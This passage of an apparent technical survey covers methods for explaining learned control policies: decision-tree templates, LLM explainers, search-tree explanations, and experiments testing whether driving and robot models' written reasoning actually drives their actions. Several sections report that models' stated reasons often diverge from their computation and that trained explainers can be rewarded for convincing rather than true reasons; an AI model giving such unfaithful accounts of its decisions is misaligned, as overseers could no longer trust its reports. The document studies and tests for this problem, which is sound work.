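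Finally, the method adds the distal action, a later action that the current one makes possible. The idea came from 240 explanations people wrote of the agent's play, many of which mentioned what the agent would do next. A recurrent neural network predicts the later action from the sequence of preceding states and actions. If that action is also on the causal chain, the template includes it, for example in an explanation that the agent trains marines to enable an attack.

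In the printed example of such a text, the number of units is "less than the optimal number 18". A decision tree's thresholds only separate one action from another and don't make a number optimal, so whoever wrote the template added that word. Templates can therefore introduce unsupported claims too, but the same claim appears every time, so the builder can find it and correct it once.

For the race car, a causal graph might show that braking lowers the speed, which reduces the risk of sliding and helps keep the car on the track. The graph would then provide a basis for "To avoid sliding off", but that basis would be a claim about roads, not about the policy. The explanation should put the claim in a separate sentence, such as "Braking here also reduces the risk of sliding." Someone also has to draw the graph. A policy learned by imitation has no reward to serve as the end of the causal chain,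 so the teacher or the builder would have to state the goal as well.

### A language model that reads the decision path

Templates fail when the path is long and its tests are trivial. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated search-and-rescue task, in which an engineer and a medic explore a grid of 20 rooms. The engineer clears rubble and the medic rescues victims. The path behind one of the engineer's steps has 32 lines, most of them like "engineer is not in room (3, 2)", and a template would turn each line into a clause. An expert explained the same step by saying that room (2, 2) contains rubble and the engineer may be moving east to remove it.

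Zhang and colleagues get a language model to write in this way in three stages:

1. They copy the policy into a decision tree over several rounds, as VIPER does. The builder does this once per agent.
2. For the state in question, a program follows the tree from the root to the action and records the tests.
3. The program turns each test into a line of text and puts the lines into a prompt, and the language model writes the explanation.

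The prompt has four parts. The first describes the environment and corrects assumptions the model would otherwise make. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that the model reversed north and south and assumed rubble blocks movement, which it doesn't in this task. The second part explains that the lines are the features the agent considered, and that the agent may not be acting optimally. The third contains three examples by a human expert who did not know which strategy the policy followed. The fourth contains the path and the action, and is the only part that changes between explanations.

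The warning about optimality matters because a language model tends to explain what a sensible agent would be doing. Yet the examples in the prompt encourage this. In the Pacman example, the features include food to the south and no ghost there, and the expert's explanation adds that this creates "a safe path to increase Pacman's score". The score does not appear in any line of the path. A model that imitates this example will add purposes of its own. The expert's text about the engineer is a better example because it uses "it appears" and "may be" where it guesses. A builder could also write examples that contain no purposes, or that list them separately under "possible reason".

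Because the tree is a surrogate, the system produces an explanation only if the tree and the policy choose the same action. They agreed in 83% to 100% of cases in the search-and-rescue task, depending on the agent and its strategy. The figure was 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with simple goals. A quarter of the actions in BabyAI would therefore go unexplained, and these may include the unusual ones a teacher is most likely to ask about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even when the two agree, the policy may have chosen the action on a different basis, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

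A builder whose policy is already a tree can skip the first stage and use the policy's own path, which removes both problems. For a structured policy, the prompt could instead contain the calculation, with a line for each variable giving its value and the weights on its connections, but there is less experience with this. Zhang and colleagues expect their approach to work better for high-level explanations, such as "the robot went to the kitchen", than for detailed motor commands. Steering is closer to a motor command.

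### A language model that reads logged behaviour

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses SySLLM to summarize an agent's strategy from recordings of what the agent does. SySLLM does not use any of the policy's structure.

Two programs called captioners turn each step of a recording into text. One describes the observation, such as a locked door ahead with a key to its left, and the other names the action, such as "move forward". The captions go into a log with the reward and episode number. Admoni and colleagues logged 50 episodes for each agent in the MiniGrid grid worlds. The prompt contains general instructions, a task description, the log, and a request for a concise summary.

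If the log is too long for the language model, the program splits it, has the model summarize each part, and then has the model summarize those summaries. The log for Crafter, a survival game with long episodes, had to be split even though it covered only five episodes.

Since a language model gives a different answer each time, SySLLM requests several candidate summaries. An embedding model converts each one to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program averages these lists. It then ranks the candidates by their distance from the average and picks the one in the middle of the ranking, because the closest would be too general and the furthest too peculiar. This step does not check whether a summary is true, so a mistake that most of the candidates share will almost certainly appear in the chosen one.

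The summaries describe habits that would take a long time to spot in a video. One agent that could see only a small area "follows a right-wall method", meaning it moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns. But the log contains only what the agent observed and did, so any claim about how it decides is a guess. All the experts who reviewed one summary rejected its claim that the agent frequently checks for walls in adjacent tiles. Another claim, that an agent "jumps gap consistently", is listed in a table with the agent's 100% success rate as evidence. The agent got past the lava every time, but MiniGrid has no jump action.

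Logs are also poor evidence of what a policy ignores. If the speed controller had driven only on a straight road, its log would be consistent with the sentence "It responds only to speed", but equally consistent with a policy that slows down for every corner.

### A language model that reads a search tree

Some agents plan each action by simulating what might happen next, so they have no fixed set of tests to follow. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures, explores the promising branches more, and stores how often it visited each branch and how well that branch turned out. Every decision can involve a large new tree, so the explanation has to start from the person's question.

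An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built an explainer for a service that assigns passengers to vehicles. A dispatcher fills in a question template, and a program translates it into a logical formula, checks the formula against the search tree and puts the result into a second template. "Is it expected that passenger 1 will be dropped off late?" becomes

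$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_{\text{allowed}})$$

where t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d the requested time and t_allowed the permitted delay. The operator AG means that the condition holds at every point of every simulated future.

In a sample answer, the passenger wants to arrive by 5:33 PM, and the vehicle misses this time in about 10% of roughly 150 simulated futures, with an average delay of 23 minutes. The formula is false if the passenger is late in even one future. An and colleagues also give a translation of nearly the same question, AG(t_est > t_allowed), which is true only if she is late in every future. If she is late in 10% of the futures, both formulas are false. An explainer that reported only true or false could then deny both that she will be on time and that she will be late. The percentage and the range of delays prevent this, so the answer must include them.

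Dispatchers could ask only questions that fitted a template. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, let them type anything, and use language models at both ends of the process:

1. A language model decides whether the question concerns a particular decision, and if so, which of 26 types it belongs to, or whether it is a general question about the planner or the service.
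2. For a particular decision, the model translates the question into variables and logic, guided by examples for that type.
3. An ordinary program calculates the evidence. It may read a value from one node of the search tree, average over many nodes, or compare two branches.
4. For a general question, the program instead retrieves passages from a knowledge base of about 3,000 words.
5. A language model writes the answer from the question and the evidence.

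This division of labour also suits structured policies, because the language model never does the arithmetic. The model can still choose the wrong type of question, and the dispatcher then gets correct numbers for a question she didn't ask. The text should therefore repeat the question as the system understood it.

The formulas and scoring functions must be rewritten for every new task. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out. A language model identifies the state and action in question, and hand-written rules check whether the search explored that branch enough. If it did not, the planner runs more simulations from that point. The model then writes the answer directly from the visit counts, values and risks. The extra simulations are a good idea for any "why not" question, since a planner often has little data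 on the actions it passed over.

The writing is less reliable without the formulas. In Lu and colleagues' printed sample, an agent on slippery ice moves left. The text gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. It also omits one available action, so the reader can't tell whether the agent rejected that action or never explored it. A template that took each number from the tree would have avoided the contradiction.

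### Explainers trained for the task

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model to explain a particular policy. The model receives the context of a decision, such as the preceding states, actions and rewards, but not the decision itself, so it can't just restate the action. It writes its reasoning, and other language models use this explanation and the context to estimate how likely each possible decision is. The explaining model gets a higher reward when they assign a higher probability to the policy's actual decision.

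The explainer also gets a reward for each sentence. Suppose a reader gives "brake" a probability of 0.3 before the explanation, 0.5 after its first sentence and 0.9 after its second. The rewards for the two sentences are the increases, 0.2 and 0.4. The readers are language models, which can be wrong about what people would infer. Yang and colleagues therefore train another network, a rectified flow model, to generate a range of plausible judgments, and use the average as the reward instead of the readers' estimates.

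This training favours explanations that let a reader infer the action, whether or not they match the computation. "The car might slide off" makes any reader more likely to expect braking, so the explainer would be rewarded for it even though the tree has no variable for grip. Hiding the decision doesn't prevent this, because the model can learn which actions go with which situations and then give whatever reasons sound convincing.

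Training the explainer is a further obstacle in teaching, because each policy needs its own explainer and the policy changes whenever the teacher adds a demonstration. A trained explainer keeps describing the old policy until someone retrains it, whereas a template uses the new weights immediately.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Coverage | Readability | Cost | Room for invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
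| Template on a decision path | Why and why not, for single actions | Good for short paths, poor for long ones | Very low | Only the fixed words of the template |
| Predicates with simplification | When the policy takes an action | Good with few predicates | Someone writes the predicates | Low, but the text can cover states nobody recorded |
| Causal chain with decision nodes | Why, why not and what comes next | Good, if stiff | Someone draws a causal graph, and two models need training | Goals come from the graph, and the filter can hide real tests |
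| Language model with a decision path | Single actions on which tree and policy agree | Good even for long paths | One round of copying, then one request per explanation | Purposes and some facts |
| Language model with logs | The policy in general | Very good | Captioners, many episodes and several requests | Large, since any reason that fits the behaviour will do |
| Language model with logic on a search tree | 26 types of question, plus background | Good | Formulas and scoring functions for each task | Small in the numbers, larger in the choice of formula |
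| Trained explainer | Any decision whose context fits into text | Good | New training for each policy | Large, since training rewards what convinces a reader |

Templates are the best starting point for a policy with named parts and a teacher who wants to change it. They require almost no resources, keep the thresholds visible and stay up to date after every correction. Simplified predicates can answer her questions about when the policy does something. A language model becomes worthwhile when paths are too long to read, or when she wants to ask questions in her own words. It should work from the path or from calculated evidence, and the interface should show that evidence next to the text. In the braking example, the teacher could then see that the path contains a corner and a speed but nothing about sliding.

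## Testing the sentences against the policy's computation

An explanation can still be wrong when every variable in it has the right name. The builder can find out by experiment, because a policy is a program that runs on any situation someone gives it. The test has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself.
2. Turn each claim into a prediction of what the policy will do in specific situations.
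3. Run the policy in those situations.
4. Count, for each claim, how often the action matches the prediction.

Some claims fail at step two because they give no prediction. "The policy brakes when a corner is just ahead" can't be tested until someone puts a number on "just ahead". "The policy brakes to avoid sliding off" implies that a wetter road will change when the braking starts, and the small braking tree fails that test. The builder should rewrite or delete any claim that gives no prediction, because no result could count against it.

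### The speed controller after training

Suppose a language model wrote this summary of the constant-speed controller before training:

> The policy aims for 60. It accelerates below 60 and brakes above 60.

The teacher then drove her laps more slowly than that, and training moved the desired speed to 45. The accelerator is now 0.01 × max(0, 45 − speed), and the brake is 0.01 × max(0, speed − 45).

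| Speed | Prediction from the summary | Accelerator | Brake | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Accelerate | 0.15 | 0 | Yes |
| 40 | Accelerate | 0.05 | 0 | Yes |
| 50 | Accelerate | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 60 | Neither pedal | 0 | 0.15 | No |
| 70 | Brake | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |

The summary predicts the right pedal in three of five cases. The two errors, at 50 and 60, are more useful than the score because they show that the policy switches from accelerator to brake between 40 and 50. In one more run, at 45, the policy leaves both pedals at zero. Changing 60 to 45 in the summary makes it right in all five cases.

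The score also depends on how much detail the summary includes and which speeds are tested. If the summary had included the pedal settings, such as 0.3 at a speed of 30, all five predictions would have been wrong by 0.15. If the test speeds had been 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, the false summary would have scored five out of five.

Testing the summary only at speeds from a recorded drive could miss its error, although replaying a drive is the most convenient way to choose the speeds. A car that starts from rest on a level road accelerates towards 45 and never goes faster. The summary predicts acceleration at all of these speeds, so it would match the whole recording. To reveal the error, the builder has to set the speed by hand or start the car above 45. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' InterPReT study could start it above 45 themselves, because they could choose the car's initial speed, position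 and orientation for a test drive. A teacher who started her car at 55 would see it brake, and could conclude that the summary was wrong.

The language model made no mistake in this example, since 60 was correct when it wrote the summary. InterPReT's summaries can go out of date in the same way, so the builder has to check them after training. A test result also holds only for the weights the builder tested, so it makes sense to save the predictions and test them again after every round of training, as programmers rerun tests of their code.

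### Changing what the text names and what it leaves out

A text that gives a reason for an action also implies that whatever it leaves out made no difference. The builder needs a separate intervention for each half of this claim. Take the sentence "The policy brakes because there is a corner ahead", on a track where most corners have a barrier. Four different policies would all brake in a corner with a barrier:

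| The policy brakes if there is | Remove only the corner | Remove only the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| A corner | Stops braking | Still brakes |
| A barrier | Still brakes | Stops braking |
| A corner and a barrier | Stops braking | Stops braking |
| A corner or a barrier | Still brakes | Still brakes |

The sentence is a complete explanation only of the first policy. If the builder removes only the corner, which the sentence names, the first and third policies look the same. If the builder removes only the barrier, which the sentence omits, the first and fourth look the same. The builder can identify the first policy by using both interventions.

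The fourth policy also shows how a true reason can fail the test. The corner alone is enough to make this policy brake, but removing it has no effect while the barrier is there. When removing either one alone doesn't change the action, the builder should remove both, then put them back one at a time.

An explanation can omit any number of things. The graph of a structured policy reduces the number to consider, so "It responds only to speed" needs no experiment for the speed controller. For a network that receives pixels, the builder has to choose what to change, and should begin with things, such as the barrier, that usually appear together with the reason the explanation names.

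In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) changed game scenes to test explanations of agents' behavior drawn from saliency maps of the screen. In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and researchers had claimed from such maps that agents learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel. If the claim were right, the highlighting should have moved with it, but it did not do so reliably and seemed to depend on where the tunnel was. They recommend treating explanations drawn from saliency maps as hypotheses to test.

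Moving a tunnel is easy if the game's code allows it. With real camera images, someone has to edit the picture, and any traces of a removed object can spoil the test. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects from driving footage together with their shadows and reflections. They discarded a scene if, for example, the red glare of a removed vehicle's taillights remained.

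### True of the tree, false of the network

If the text describes a surrogate, such as a decision tree, step three has to run the original network. Otherwise the builder tests the description against the tree it came from, and the description will pass even where the tree differs from the network.

A tree can also match the network's action for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an engineer who steps east in the search-and-rescue task. The engineer would take this step whether its strategy was to explore every room before clearing any rubble or to clear rubble as soon as it appears. A tree that had learned the wrong strategy would still predict the step, but the explanation would give the teacher the wrong reason, and she would notice only when the engineer reached some rubble.

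Fidelity measures only how often actions match, so it cannot detect this. The surrogate trees in the previous section matched their agents' actions in 68% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. The figure for StarCraft II was 97%. Even at that rate, a tree for a simulated race car that makes 25 decisions a second would be wrong about 45 times a minute.

Averages are especially misleading when the important states are rare. Suppose a network brakes in 20 of 1,000 recorded states, all of them emergencies, and its tree never brakes. The tree's fidelity is 98%, but the sentence "The policy never brakes" is false of the network in all 20 emergencies. Small trees are prone to this error because fitting normally minimizes the number of mismatches, so the few available tests go to common states.

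Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, describe the same problem in share trading. On most days it makes little difference whether a trader buys, but on a few days the price moves sharply and nearly all the profit depends on the decision. They therefore take into account how much each action gains or loses, using a quantity called the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

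Q is the expected future reward after an action, as in VIPER, and V(s) is the expected future reward if the agent follows the network from state s onward. In the steering examples for VIPER, the three actions were worth 10, 10 and 9 on the straight, and 10, 2 and −30 on the cliff road. If the network always picks an action worth 10, the worst mismatch has an advantage of −1 on the straight and −40 on the cliff road. Twenty such mismatches reduce the expected reward by 20 on the straight and 800 on the cliff road, although fidelity is the same in both cases.

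Dispoto and colleagues train a simple surrogate to keep this loss small and to give each action nearly the same probability as the network does. Without the second requirement, a surrogate could get as much reward as the network while acting differently, and its explanation would describe a different strategy.

A policy that learned only from demonstrations has no reward, so the builder cannot calculate advantages without adding one. The simplest alternative is to list the dangerous situations by hand, such as high speed near a corner or a car at the edge of the track, and report fidelity and the number of cases for each. Better still, the builder can use the tree only to write the sentences and test every claim on the network. If the tree brakes for corners within 20 m, the builder can check whether the network brakes at 19 m but not at 21 m. The network may have no fixed threshold and start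 braking at 17 m or 23 m depending on the speed.

### Policies that write their reasons before they act

Some policies write their own explanations. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and several recent ones first write some reasoning, such as "The car should stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk." In most of these, the part that chooses the movement receives this text as input, so the builder can change only the text and see whether the action changes to match.

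*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy chooses its action. Under the paper's strict definition of the latter, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the reasoning must make the car turn right, and the image must not be able to restore the original action by another route.

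Ordinary training does not guarantee that the text reflects how the model chose the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the usual objective as a weighted sum of the text error and the action error. A model could make both errors small by computing the text and the action separately from the same image.

Early evidence suggested that the reasoning a driving model writes does not cause its plan. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that training models without the reasoning made little difference to their planning scores, while training them without information about the car's motion and route lowered the scores sharply. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a byproduct of training. But Manalu and colleagues point out that this compares separately trained models, so it cannot show whether a particular model uses the text it has written.

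Manalu and colleagues edited the text of four finished driving models. In one edit, they rewrote the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right, and measured the average distance d between the old path and the new one. Any change of wording can move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the result with what happens when the cameras go blank:

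$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}}{d_{\text{blank cameras}}}$$

Separately, they took scenes in which the unedited text announced a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. Three of the models drove the same set of real-world scenes:

| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Path ends on the stated side |
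|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matches the path, but rewriting the decision in the text changes the path less than deleting the text altogether, so the presence of text matters more than its content. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may well determine both the text and the path. For this reason, Foutter and colleagues treat agreement between text and action as necessary but not sufficient, since a policy can write text that fits the action perfectly while computing the action in some other way.

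Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Wrong text changes its path, but the direction it states matches the path less than half the time. The true match could be better than this suggests, because a car that nudges right in a long left-hand bend still ends up on the left. Deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model seems not to need the text to find its path.

The 19% is harder to interpret. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and a car that nudges right instead of left may need to move only a metre or so, in which case the average effect of 0.64 m would be considerable. The measure also covers only how far the path moved, not whether the car went in the direction the edited text called for.

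### Two results for the same robot

DeepThinkVLA is a robot policy that writes its reasoning before every ten steps of movement. Two research groups edited that reasoning and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both. "Turn on the stove", for example, became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated attempts at ten tabletop tasks under each condition:

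| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Under the same wrong instruction, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and improved results on all ten tasks, so the robot clearly uses the text. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted a nearly complete recovery, and success stayed 38 points below the normal level. The reasoning is therefore not faithful by Foutter and colleagues' strict definition, since the wrong instruction may still affect the action without going through the reasoning. Some of the shortfall could also come from the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning, or from the way the researchers inserted the reasoning.

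In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the robot's instruction correct and replaced only its reasoning text, with 100 simulated attempts per condition. The robot succeeded in 86% of attempts with its own text, 89% with text the researchers had corrected, 91% with text that reversed the intended action (for example, from "grasp" to "release"), 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences was statistically significant. The edits changed between 19% and 27% of the gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text implied.

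They also compared the robot's unedited statements with its finger movements. When the text mentioned a grasp or a release, the fingers moved accordingly in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15%, and did not move noticeably in 76%. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the text can mention a grasp while the arm is still on its way, but the opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

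The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Trinh and colleagues ran their main experiment on tasks that all share one scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image what it has to do. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the task, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than about 10 points with their 100 attempts, so they could have missed an effect of that size. Their robot also had a correct instruction throughout. The text probably matters most when it contains something the robot cannot get from the image or the instruction.

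Karnik and colleagues found a clearer effect in Alpamayo-1.5. They trained a second model to predict, while the text is being written, whether it will be correct, and to steer the choice of words if it probably won't be. They did not change the driving model. The share of correct texts rose from 76% to 90%. In 300 difficult driving scenes, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, but across all 888 scenes the drop from 16.2% to 15.3% was not statistically significant.

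The researchers classed a scene as difficult if the car strayed more than 30 m from the recorded route without steering. Some of those runs were probably unlucky and would have gone better on a second try. This casts some doubt on the improvement in the car's path, but less on the fall in collisions, because a comparison method that picked the best of four texts in the same scenes left the collision rate unchanged.

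### What to make of the written reasons

On a sceptical reading of these experiments, the model produces the text alongside the action but doesn't use it to choose the action. This fits AutoVLA's weak response to rewritten decisions and the robot that works just as well with gibberish. Foutter and colleagues also found that further training of an Alpamayo model often improved its paths even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no correlation across models between how well they answered questions about causes in a traffic scene and how accurately they planned a path.

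On a more favourable reading, the model does use the text, but the text is often redundant. Deleting a sentence about a red light changes nothing if the model can already see the light, but the same model may still follow a sentence that contains something new. The rescue by correct reasoning in Trinh and colleagues' experiment supports this reading. So does an earlier robot experiment they cite, in which success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when the reasoning was rewritten using people's feedback.

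The favourable reading explains more of the results, but it helps only someone who wants to steer the robot. A teacher who wants to know why the robot acted gains little from text that could have influenced the action but didn't. Editing the text also tests only the reasons given in it. In Manalu and colleagues' experiments, the models correctly stopped mentioning an object once it was gone from the image, but the new path did not always follow the new text.

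The timing of an edit can also change the result. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that changes to an agent's reasoning have less influence once the agent strongly prefers an action. An edit near the end of the text could therefore leave the action unchanged even if an earlier one would have changed it.

Before showing such text to a teacher, the builder should run the policy with several versions of it:

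- **The original text, inserted by hand.** The action should stay the same. If it changes, the method of inserting text is interfering with the test.
- **A paraphrase.** This measures how far wording alone moves the action.
- **The opposite decision.** The action should change in the direction the new text implies, and by more than the paraphrase changed it.
- **Gibberish of the same length.** If this has as much effect as the opposite decision, the content probably matters little. Srivastava and colleagues used a similar control for their language-bottleneck policies, and agents trained with deliberately wrong rules learned more slowly.
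- **The original text with a changed scene.** If the action changes although the text does not, the policy is responding to something other than the text.

A model can pass in one kind of situation and fail in another, so the builder should run all five tests wherever the teacher is likely to rely on the text. If the model fails the third test, the teacher should not try to correct the policy by rewriting its reasons, because the policy may well keep acting as before.

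## Testing the language model that writes the sentences

The tests in the previous section check one explanation at a time. A language model writes a new explanation for each question a teacher asks, so the builder also has to know how often its explanations are wrong, and in which situations.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about driving, Pong and landing spacecraft, so they can plausibly explain an action without using the prompt's information about the policy. Suppose training had gone badly and the small braking tree accelerated when a corner was within 20 m and the speed was above 50. Given that path through the tree, a language model might write, "The car is leaving the corner, so the policy picks up speed." Good drivers do accelerate out of corners, but the tree has no variable for leaving a corner. Researchers call such invented statements hallucinations.

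If a policy drives well, a language model can usually describe it correctly from what it already knows about driving. Testing only on good policies therefore can't show whether the model used its input. The test has to include policies or situations for which that knowledge would give a false description.

### Policies whose intentions are known

Zhang and colleagues tested their decision-path method on policies they had written by hand, so they knew what each agent was trying to do. In the search-and-rescue task, Search agents explored every room first, Rescue agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, and Fixed agents ignored both and moved in a set pattern.

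GPT-4 explained each action from one of three prompts. The first contained the decision path, the second contained the current observation and a sample of the agent's other observations and actions, and the third contained only the current observation. A human expert then checked whether each explanation correctly named the agent's strategy and its goal, which was the specific room it was heading for. Each figure for Search and Rescue comes from 20 explanations. In the ambiguous cases, both strategies call for the same action at the current step but different actions at the next.

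| Strategy and situation | Expert checked | Decision path | Raw states | Current observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous | Strategy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Search, ambiguous | Goal | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Search, goal further away | Strategy | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, goal further away | Goal | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Search, goal one step away | Strategy | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search, goal one step away | Goal | 70% | 95% | 90% |
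| Rescue, ambiguous | Strategy | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Rescue, goal further away | Strategy | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Fixed | Strategy | 80% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-4 could not determine from the current observation alone which strategy had produced an ambiguous action. The correct answer was that it could be either, but GPT-4 tended to describe the agent as a rescuer, which was wrong in every ambiguous Search case and right in 70% of the ambiguous Rescue cases. A builder who had tested only Rescue agents would have mistaken the 70% accuracy for an understanding of the agent's strategy.

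The sampled actions contained evidence of the strategy, but they didn't help GPT-4 in the ambiguous Search cases. The decision path helped because most tests on a Search agent's path check whether a room has been explored, which makes it harder to explain the agent's behavior as rescue.

Twenty explanations are enough to establish the largest of these differences. If 18 of 20 are correct, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and if none are correct, it could be as high as about 17%. But the results of 70% and 75% for Rescue agents with a goal further away differ by only one explanation.

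The prompts also differed in ways besides the decision path. The path was written in sentences, whereas the other two prompts described each room with a row of zeros and ones. Only the path prompt warned that the agent might not be acting optimally, which discourages the assumption that every agent is a rescuer. The worked example printed for the other two prompts may have encouraged that assumption. The paper labels the example as a case of Search, and three rooms are still unexplored, yet the expert's explanation has the engineer moving towards rubble. The path probably accounts for most of the gap, but a fairer comparison would put the same warning and the same kind of text in all three prompts.

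The path was much less helpful for naming the goal. Zhang and colleagues write that it gave the most accurate explanations everywhere except for Rescue agents with a goal further away. Their table shows another exception, since GPT-4 named the right room more often without the path when a Search agent was one step from its goal. A path contains only the features the tree tested, so it may include several rooms without showing which one the agent is heading for. An explanation can then correctly state that the engineer is looking for rubble but name the wrong pile. Adding the current observation to the path might help, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for the related problem of predicting the agent's next action.

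GPT-4 had to base that prediction on the explanation it had just written. With Fixed agents, it named the strategy in only 5% of cases when given raw states, compared with 80% when given the decision path. Yet it predicted 65% of the next actions correctly from raw states and only 40% from the path. From raw states, it had detected that the agent moved north and south, but not why. A language model's correct predictions are therefore poor evidence that its explanation is right.

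Invented statements were far rarer with the decision path than with either of the other prompts. The raw states sometimes led to more of them than the current observation alone, so a longer log does not necessarily make the text safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is more cautious when it has little to go on. The rate of invented statements did not correlate significantly with how well GPT-4 predicted the next action, so the builder has to measure the two separately. Leaving this check to the teacher would be risky, as the next section explains.

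The method dates from *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), and GPT-4 came out the same year, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the design is easy to reuse. For a race car, the builder could write one policy that brakes for corners and another that brakes for barriers, then ask the language model to explain why each brakes at a corner with a barrier. If it gives the same explanation for both, it is not using the prompt's information about the policies.

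### Hiding the name of the game

Another approach is to disguise the task so that the language model cannot recognize it. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* with Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task that Zhu and colleagues also used. The study gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 the states, actions and rewards from the last steps of 44 failed landings and asked them to explain why each landing failed. In the disguised version, the researchers removed every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the order of the numbers that describe the craft.

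Without the name, all three models wrote more concisely and followed the instructions more closely. DeepSeek-R1's explanations also became more correct, but those by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider this consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drawing on memorized knowledge of the game and DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the data, though they add that the differences were modest and the disguise may have been incomplete. A drop in correctness is hard to interpret anyway, because a model can infer useful facts from the name, such as that the craft is supposed to land upright. A human expert might also explain the crash less well without it. The models were also explaining why a craft crashed, which is mostly a question about physics, and they never saw how the policy chose its actions.

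A more direct test is to keep the task and change the policy. The builder can swap "accelerate" and "brake" in the small tree and ask for explanations of both versions. If the text for the swapped tree still describes the car slowing down for corners, that description must come from the language model's memory. The builder can also replace the names with neutral ones, such as "variable A" and "action 2", and translate the answer back. The thresholds and the direction of each test should be the same in both texts. If they differ, the familiar names have influenced the content of the explanation as well as its wording.

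These tests could help settle whether GPT-4 explains INSIGHT's equations from the formulas or, as Kohler and colleagues suspect, from its knowledge of the games. The suspicion is reasonable because Luo and colleagues' prompt describes the game's goal and the effects of the actions, partly to steer the explanations towards solving the task. But the prompt also requires explanations to stick to the policy's expressions and to be based on the action scores and probabilities. When GPT-4 explains a single action, it also receives gradients that measure how strongly each coordinate affects that action's probability.

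The printed example for Pong is evidence against the suspicion that GPT-4 explains the game from memory. GPT-4 identified the height of the opponent's paddle as an influence on the decision to stay still, because its coefficient was −0.13, and left out the ball because its coefficients were small. An explanation from memory would mention the ball. The mistakes in the example don't look like memories of Pong either. GPT-4 stated that the agent is less likely to move up when its own paddle is already moving up. This follows from one intermediate term in the equations, but another term also depends on the paddle, and its effect is hard to determine. GPT-4 also misread which way the agent's paddle was moving, possibly because the coordinates were unsteady.

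One example can't show how often GPT-4 relies on memory, and Luo and colleagues leave a quantitative evaluation of the explanations to future work. A simple evaluation would be to flip the sign of a coefficient, such as the −0.13, ask GPT-4 for a new explanation, and count how often the text changes to match. GPT-4's knowledge of Pong could not produce the change, because the game would stay the same.

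### An exact reference

Hand-written policies come with known intentions, but a builder needs another reference to check statements about the task itself, such as that a position is dangerous or that a different action would have been better. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle*, calculate the correct answers. A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes a complete description of a task, including how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and works out exact probabilities. For every state s, theirs calculates:

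- V(s), the highest possible probability of eventually reaching the goal from s.
- Q(s, a), the same probability if the agent first takes action a and then makes the best possible choices.
- D(s), the lowest possible probability of ending up in an unsafe state.

Outside the goal, the first two are related by

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s') \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In the previous section, V stood for what an agent can expect if it follows its own network. Here it assumes perfect play.

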